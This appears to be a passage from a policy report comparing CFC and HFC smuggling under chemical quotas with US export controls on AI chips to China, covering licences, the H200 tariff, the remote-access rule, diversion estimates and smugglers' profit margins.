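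As rich countries became harder to supply, smugglers turned to developing countries, which began to limit their own CFCs in 1999. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* cites an estimate that the illegal trade amounted to 20,000 tons a year, about a fifth of world production. In Malaysia, smugglers sold CFC-12 as its replacement, HFC-134a, because HFC-134a sold for $90 a cylinder and CFC-12 for $40, so a business there could buy the banned chemical without knowing it.

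Closing factories cut off the supply to all these markets at once. China agreed to shut its CFC plants by 2007 instead of 2010, in return for money from the Multilateral Fund. Demand was also falling, because carmakers had stopped using CFC-12 by 1994 and older cars were wearing out. DeSombre predicted in 2000 that this fall in demand would make the black market short-lived. But American smuggling had halved by 1997, when about 80 million cars still used CFC-12, so ageing equipment cannot explain that drop.

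The timing suggests that enforcement reduced American smuggling in the late 1990s, and that plant closures and the scrapping of old cars ended most of the rest over the following decade. The evidence does not show more precisely how much each factor contributed.

### The CFC-11 emissions

In May 2018, eight years after the worldwide ban on CFC-11, scientists reported that the atmosphere contained significantly more of it than expected. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, at a rate scientists can estimate. If factories have stopped making it and only old foam and equipment release it, its concentration should fall predictably. The measurements were higher than predicted and pointed to new production and use in East Asia.

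EIA traced the CFC-11 to Chinese manufacturers of polyurethane foam. Its investigators interviewed 21 companies in 10 provinces, and 18 confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam panels and sprays. *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* (2018), published by the Australian trade association VASA, reports that laboratory tests found CFC-11 in all three foam samples from factories EIA had investigated. In 2016, environmental officials in Shandong province had already warned that foam makers were still using a large volume of illegal CFC-11.

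The Montreal Protocol's monitoring had missed this for years. Border licences could not have detected it, because companies were making and using the chemical within one country.

China responded with a nationwide enforcement campaign, and emissions fell quickly. EIA cites the 2022 Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion, which put global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 and 2020 at 45,000 tonnes a year, give or take 10,000. This suggests that most of the unexpected emissions since 2012 had ended. The remaining emissions could have occurred without any new production, because old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades.

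### Smuggling under quotas on hydrofluorocarbons

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older refrigerants, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments are now cutting their supply with quotas. The European Union started its cuts in 2015. As it approached a 37% cut in 2018, HFC prices peaked at 6 to 13 times their 2015 level and smuggling surged.

Many importers openly declared HFCs to customs without having the quota for them, and officers let the shipments through. EIA found that the imports European customs recorded in 2018 were too high to comply with the quota. In its survey of 18 people in the industry, 72% had seen or been offered refrigerant in illegal disposable cylinders, though a survey this small is weak evidence of the size of the trade.

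The European quota counts HFCs by their effect on the climate, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. One kilogram of the refrigerant R-404A uses 3.9 tonnes of quota, so smuggling it avoids much more quota than smuggling a kilogram of a gas with a smaller climate effect. R-404A accounted for 35% of refrigerant seizures worldwide in 2020. The United States also weights its HFC allowances, using the "exchange values" listed in EPA's *Analysis of 2022-2025 HFC Allocation Program Data* (2026).

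Since 2025 the European Union has also charged companies for their quota. Its 2024 regulation on fluorinated gases sets the price at €3 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or nearly €12 for a kilogram of R-404A. Like the small tax added to a quota in the invented chip market, this charge should leave the market price and the smuggler's margin about the same as long as the quota limits supply. If the quota stopped limiting supply, the charge would raise the price, and smugglers could profit by avoiding it.

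European penalties have often been too small to deter smuggling. In 2020 a representative of Koura, an HFC producer, estimated that a smuggler could make €200,000 from one shipment and might face a fine of only €5,000. On those figures, smuggling would be profitable unless officials caught more than 97% of shipments, leaving aside the value of the confiscated goods. European authorities seized over 918 tonnes of HFCs between 2018 and 2020. But EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever*, based on a 2024 investigation, found that significant smuggling continued and attributed it to high profits and weak enforcement.

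The United States set up a task force against HFC smuggling in 2021, as it began phasing the chemicals down. In its first year the task force blocked imports equivalent to almost 900,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA also cancelled import allowances worth more than five million tonnes because it suspected their holders of breaking the licensing and reporting rules. Allowances become more valuable as the quota shrinks, so losing them becomes a heavier penalty, but it does not affect smugglers who never held any.

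The government relies on fines and prosecution against other offenders. The EPA puts the maximum civil penalty at $121,275 per violation, and in February 2024 it began Operation: Disrupt HFCs, which trained over 600 officials and led to several prosecutions. Sentences can be light. Refindustry's *EIA Highlights Online Sales of Illegal Refrigerants in U.S. Smuggling Case* (2025) reports that a San Diego man who had conspired to import and sell HFCs and HCFCs was sentenced to time served and a year of supervised release, and ordered to pay $1,500.

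The Justice Department reported 21 arrests in the American part of an international operation against illegal HFCs and pesticides. Investigators seized 1,484 pounds (about 0.7 tonnes) of fluorinated gases. The small quantity could mean that American controls have kept most illegal HFCs out, or that investigators found only a small share of what was smuggled in.

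## Which instruments do governments now use on AI chips?

The United States controls AI chips mainly through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has required a licence to send advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 BIS also issued quotas by country, which it never enforced. Since January 2026, some sales to China have been subject to a licence, a volume cap and a 25% tariff. China now licenses imports of the same chips.

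| Date | Rule | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips for China | Licence | In force, with many changes |
| October 2023 | Extension to over 40 countries and to Chinese companies anywhere | Licence | In force |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip factories on their customers | Licence | In force, and stricter since November 2026 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Licence and country quotas | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
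| January 2026 | Sales of H200-class chips to China | Licence, volume cap and tariff | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| March 2026 | Draft tying licences to the size of a purchase | Licence | Withdrawn that month |
| By August 2026 | China's controls on H200 imports | Import licence | In force |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licence above a compute threshold | In force |

### Export licences since 2022

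A licence requirement can be anything from a formality to a near-ban, depending on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of approval they normally grant the licence, under a presumption of denial they normally refuse it, and under case-by-case review they weigh each application. BIS can therefore allow or block a trade by changing its review policy, without changing the licence requirement.

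BIS says the 2022 controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that are critical for military advantage. The controls initially exempted chips that exchanged data with other chips slowly, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced this test in October 2023 with one based on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop traders from sending chips through third countries. Companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever in the world they wanted the chips.

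Chinese companies could still design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires the companies that make and package chips to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, for instance because BIS has approved the designer. This puts the burden on a handful of factories, at the stage of the supply chain with the fewest companies.

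### The quotas that BIS never enforced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement that sorted countries into tiers. The rule placed 18 countries in the top tier and limited how much computing power could go to certain others. Operators of approved data centres faced limits either on the chips they could receive in each country or on where they could put their computing power. The rule also controlled exports of model weights.

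Small buyers could receive chips without a licence, up to a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per customer each year, or about 1,700 H100s.

These quotas required BIS to count every supplier's sales to each country, but it never had to show that it could. Shortly before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, amid protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months.

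The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American rules, reasoning that their makers may have needed a licence. The US government later drafted a rule that would have made the need for a licence depend on the size of the purchase, but withdrew the draft in March 2026.

### A licence, a cap and a tariff for the H200

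On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for these exports with case-by-case review.

The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and the MI325X 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the limit to include both. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000 and stays under the presumption of denial.

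Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the US conditions for exporting H200 chips to China. Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers.

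The cap limits Chinese customers to half as many chips as American customers receive, so the limit rises with American sales. If American customers receive 400,000 chips, Chinese customers may receive 200,000, a third of the combined total. Such a cap suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it would not help one that wanted less compute in the world.

### Why the charge is an import tariff

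To collect 25% of a chip sale to China, the US government taxes the chips on their way into the United States. It probably does so because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications.

Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that the January rule's easier review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for Chinese customers would normally have no reason to pass through the United States. Under the rule, Nvidia has to import each chip, pay the tariff, have the chip tested and then export it.

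On a chip valued at $30,000, the tariff is $7,500. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but EY (2026) notes that the tariff order does not allow this. If it did, the government might have to refund the tariff as soon as the chips left for China.

White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the tariff as covering a narrow set of chips and products that are not intended for use in the United States. American data centres can import the same chips without paying it, so it is not a general tax on compute. In the invented chip market, it would be a surcharge on restricted buyers.

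The tariff's legal basis looks odd. The presidential proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which concerns the effects of imports on national security. But the chips bound for China only pass through the United States, so a challenger could argue that the tariff is a disguised export tax.

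### How many chips China received

By July 2026 the United States had licensed more Chinese buyers, but Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible. China was also holding back deliveries. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first chips had arrived under China's own import licences. Each buyer's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

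Sales then rose briefly. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason.

Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, drawing on Reuters, reports that the United States had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

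The sales and storage figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2022 at $25,000. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion. Some of the chips in Hong Kong may not yet have counted as sales.

If customs officers valued the chips at their selling price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would have raised about $600 million. The tariff probably had little effect on how many chips reached the mainland, because Chinese companies wanted more than Beijing would let in. Like a small tax added to a binding quota, it would mainly have taken money that the seller or the buyers could otherwise have kept. There is also no sign that the American volume cap limited sales.

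Other sellers can still use the American policy, as can Nvidia if it changes its mind. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported no deal on chips, although Trump suggested that sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years.

### The argument over selling

Trump defended the sales by saying the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem (BIS, 2026).

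Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had made a similar case for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He also argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Developers who buy Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes switching expensive. Their purchases also fund Nvidia's next designs instead of Huawei's.

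Beijing's import limits are a problem for this argument, since Chinese companies cannot come to depend on chips their government keeps out. In *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, Roy (2026) cites a remark by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that China was rejecting the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy. But Beijing limited imports because it wanted to rely less on American technology, so it apparently agreed with Huang that sales would increase that reliance.

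Opponents of the sales, whom Technopolis News calls China hawks, wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power and preserve the American lead. BIS had itself defended the 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to deny China advanced chips. The case for restricting sales depends on the claim, which Heim and colleagues also defend, that the developers with the most chips will build the most capable models.

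Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would increase that total by more than half. If all ten approved buyers received 100,000 chips each, the total would double.

Opponents can also object that the United States cannot enforce some of its conditions. Customs officers can collect the tariff, a laboratory can test the chips, and BIS can check the volume cap against Nvidia's sales records, all before the chips leave the country. But the customer-screening condition matters after delivery, when the chips are in China, and Ansari found export controls weakest at that stage.

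Licensing also gives officials discretion, and they may face pressure over how to use it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. This is weak evidence because the sources are anonymous, but it is the kind of capture risk that Heim and colleagues warned about.

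On balance, the volume of sales mattered more to both sides than the 25%. A few hundred million dollars is a small return for a government that believes the chips could make it lose a lead in AI, and supporters who wanted Chinese developers to stay with Nvidia needed far more chips to reach those developers.

### Licences for rented compute

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

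The remote-access rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, ended this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

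The number of chips needed to pass the threshold depends on the model.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Below the 21,000 limit for case-by-case sales to China? | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | No | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | No | 223 |

Sastry and colleagues' power figures imply that 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. Training a frontier model takes at least 10,000 chips, so the 758-H100 threshold also covers companies that rent far too few to train one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

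To stop customers from staying below the threshold by splitting rentals between sites, the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a single system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 750 H100s at each of several unlinked sites. These chips could run many copies of a model but would be poorly suited to one large training run.

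AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) finds the text unclear on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers of a data centre together. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rented 200 H100s in the same building, each would use about 3.2 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they would use 15.8 million. The supplier would need a licence only if the threshold applies to the combined total.

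### Who has to check the customers

BIS leaves much of the checking to the companies that sell chips. A seller must obtain information about how a data centre screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. This gives the seller a reason to ask, whereas punishing only actual knowledge would encourage sellers not to.

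Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the checks extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. A company in an unrestricted country is covered if it rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The duties also continue after delivery. If a data centre later starts providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the current owner was not involved in the original sale.

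The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. This brings the number of countries for which exporters need licences to about 45, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Changes from July 2026 ease the rules for the United Arab Emirates, where most shipments need a licence but officials presume approval.

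BIS has also put pressure on governments. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

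### Gaps and legal doubts

The rule restricts exports, so it does not cover chips installed in the United States. National Law Review notes that, as written, the rule still allows a Chinese company to rent computing power from an American data centre. The rule also makes an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Katten warns that the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exception by requiring such data centres to get a licence after 90 days.

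WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for everything in the rule. BIS had previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access, which suggests that it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed the bill. The government may also have been divided, since BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

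BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable, and companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice have reason to contest them.

China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). BIS issued the rule without the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule is already in force, but the public can comment on it until January 2027.

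Data centres that already provide significant computing power to restricted customers must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. AnJie Broad puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stresses that they must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS has not explained what will happen to a data centre whose application is still pending at the deadline.

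## How many AI chips are diverted, and what would make diversion unprofitable?

Export licences keep AI chips out of China only if buyers elsewhere don't pass their chips on, and many apparently do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents diverted through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

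If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would have provided more of China's compute than legal imports and domestic production combined.

### How the estimates work

Nobody records successful smuggling, so both organisations simulated it. CNAS modelled shell companies buying small lots from resellers outside China, and cloud providers acting as fronts to buy large lots directly from server makers. It ran the model repeatedly with random values for unknowns such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, and took its range from the spread of the results. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy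 and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways and blended the results. One estimate starts from the chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling.

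The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that has been detected is uncertain, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two largest cases cuts the alleged total to about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves 153,000. If the authorities and the press have found 25% of all smuggling, the true total is about 610,000, close to the 530,000 in the full simulation. If they have found 80%, it is 190,000, and if they have found only 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its central value of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

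For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for companies that import chips without a vendor. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The CNAS and Epoch AI totals differ mainly because they cover different years and use different units. Epoch AI compares the median estimates year by year, including one for 2025 by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology.

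| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

For 2024, Epoch AI's chip count is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI thinks fewer of the chips were older A100s. For 2025, it thinks about half the chips were from Nvidia's much faster Blackwell generation, so 280,000 chips count as 480,000 H100-equivalents.

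The similar results are weaker confirmation than they look, because Epoch AI adapted its resale model from CNAS and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024. All three also depend on the same few press investigations and indictments.

Customs records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Fisman and Wei used the same kind of gap to measure tax evasion by importers. Here it is the exporters who have a reason to hide goods, since selling these chips is legal in China. The $3.2 billion gap is worth about 100,000 chips at roughly $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for its largest case. Some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or recording errors.

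Other public records contain little evidence of diversion. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from such records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. It also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million over three years, which is less than 1% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

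Nvidia said in October that the authorities and the press had found an insignificant amount of diversion compared with the computing power China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But by Epoch AI's count, the alleged cases alone amount to about a quarter of what China made or legally imported. Nvidia could still be right if the largest allegations prove false.

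### The main cases

Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of allegations.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The co-founder pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but it alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI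 therefore uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the servers diverted.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at its sites, and Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 went to China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that the Justice and Commerce departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and the departments announced no charges in their statement, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes.

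The Earthmade case became public after Epoch AI had made its list. On 1 October, the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of Earthmade, a small Californian company. Prosecutors allege that he sold servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) adds that Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at a total price of about $7.6 million. If all $300 million was spent on similar servers at that price, with eight chips each, the total would be about 8,500 chips. No court has yet tested these allegations.

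These investigations moved slowly compared with the useful life of a chip. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and the charges came almost two and a half years later. Most of the alleged Earthmade sales took place in 2023 and 2024. Even if prosecutors win both cases, the buyers will have used the chips for years.

### What a smuggler can earn

Grey-market prices suggest that smuggling AI chips can be very profitable, although Nvidia has called it a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically". The most detailed prices are for servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which American rules bar from China.

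The price of an Nvidia B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) later cited a Financial Times report of a price above 8 million yuan. In November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

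Among older chips, H100 servers once cost about 50% more than Nvidia's official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*. While Chinese customs was holding up imports of H200 servers, they also cost about 50% more than their official Chinese price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*.

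If losing the server is the only risk, smuggling breaks even when the chance of losing it equals 1 − (legal price ÷ smuggler's price). The last column gives that chance.

| Server | Price in China | Legal price | Premium | Break-even chance of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at an earlier peak | Over $420,000 | $280,000 to $300,000 | About 50% | 33% |
| H200, during the customs hold-up | 50% above the official Chinese price | Official Chinese price | 50% | 33% |
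| B300, late 2025 | About $570,000 | $500,000 | 14% | 13% |
| B300, April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 82% | 45% |
| B300, later in 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 to $550,000 | 100% to 175% | 50% to 64% |
| B300, November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000 | 400% to 500% | 80% to 83% |

The American prices in the last row are calculated from Ferreira's ratio. Shipping, import taxes and middlemen take part of each premium, and a vendor who asks for $3.4 million may not find a buyer.

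In late 2025 the premium was only 14%. If smugglers were competing with one another, it had to cover all their costs and risks, so they can hardly have expected to lose more than one server in eight. This fits the large volumes estimated for 2025.

The Standard's sources attributed the scarcity of B300s in early 2026 to the Super Micro prosecution. Demand was also growing because Chinese companies needed more computing power to run their models. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that even the price of servers with A100 chips, a model from 2020, rose from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000.

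Higher prices suggest that enforcement made chips harder to get, but they also raise the reward for smugglers who can still deliver them. Smugglers gained about $9,000 on each B300 before costs in late 2025 and about $56,000 by April 2026. A penalty and risk of detection that used to deter people from smuggling might therefore no longer be enough.

### Does the 25% charge change the incentive?

How much the 25% charge in the January 2026 policy affects smuggling depends on the chip. The charge is large compared with the premium that restricted buyers pay for the H200, but it could have little effect on chips for which they pay several times the legal price.

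Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers* puts the price for Chinese buyers at roughly $27,000 per chip. A 25% charge on that price is $6,750. The reported 50% premium is for whole servers, but on the chip alone it would be $13,500.

Suppose Chinese companies can buy as many H200s as they want for $33,750 each, which is $27,000 plus the charge. A smuggler who gets chips elsewhere for $27,000 must sell them for less than the legal price, so he gains at most $6,750 per chip, half of what he could gain when legal chips were unavailable. If Nvidia absorbs some of the charge, he gains even less.

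The next table applies the evasion condition to these gains, using detection rates of 10% and 25%. The loss includes the value of the chip if the authorities can seize it.

| Situation | Most a smuggler gains per chip | Loss needed to deter him at 10% detection | At 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, no legal supply | $13,500 | $121,500 | $40,500 |
| H200, unlimited legal supply with the charge | $6,750 | $60,750 | $20,250 |
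| B300, April 2026 | $56,250 | $506,250 | $168,750 |
| B300, November 2026 asking price | About $345,000 | About $3.1 million | About $1 million |

If an H200 smuggler has a 25% chance of being detected, confiscating the $27,000 chip is enough of a deterrent when the smuggler has to compete with legal sales, but not when there are no legal sales.

As in the hypothetical chip market with a surcharge, legal sales reduce the smuggler's gain, while the charge increases it. The charge can therefore be defended as a source of revenue but not as a deterrent to smuggling.

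The critic is right that the present charge has no effect on the B300, because nobody may legally sell that chip to China. Legal sales with a 25% charge would have cut the smuggler's largest possible gain in April from $450,000 per server to $137,500. Even in November, when the premium was several hundred percent, legal sales at 25% above the American price would have removed most of the gain.

Premiums of several hundred percent also seem recent and limited to the newest chips. The H200 premium was 50%, and the B300 premium in late 2025 was smaller than the 25% charge would have been.

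All of this assumes unlimited legal supply, but legal supply in China has been far from unlimited. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s when Nvidia had about 700,000 available. Beijing then let in only a small share. Buyers who cannot get a legal chip will still pay the grey-market price, so the legal sales of 2026 probably did little to reduce smuggling.

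### Raising the chance of detection

Location verification would let officials learn, without sending an inspector, that a chip had moved. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require it for advanced chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies or a signal from the chip itself. A signal is the hardest of these to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University also found it the cheapest.

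One way to make such a signal hard to fake is to time a chip's replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not in the country where its owner claims to keep it, though it can't pinpoint the building.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its later actions support his account. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia announced in late November that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use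 its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits.

The bill would also make chipmakers tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) notes that this could bring Nvidia new compliance costs.

A location requirement can show officials that a chip is in Shenzhen, but they cannot confiscate it there, and the bill gives them no way to switch it off. They can only punish the exporter or cut off its supply of chips. The requirement would also do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably already reached China.

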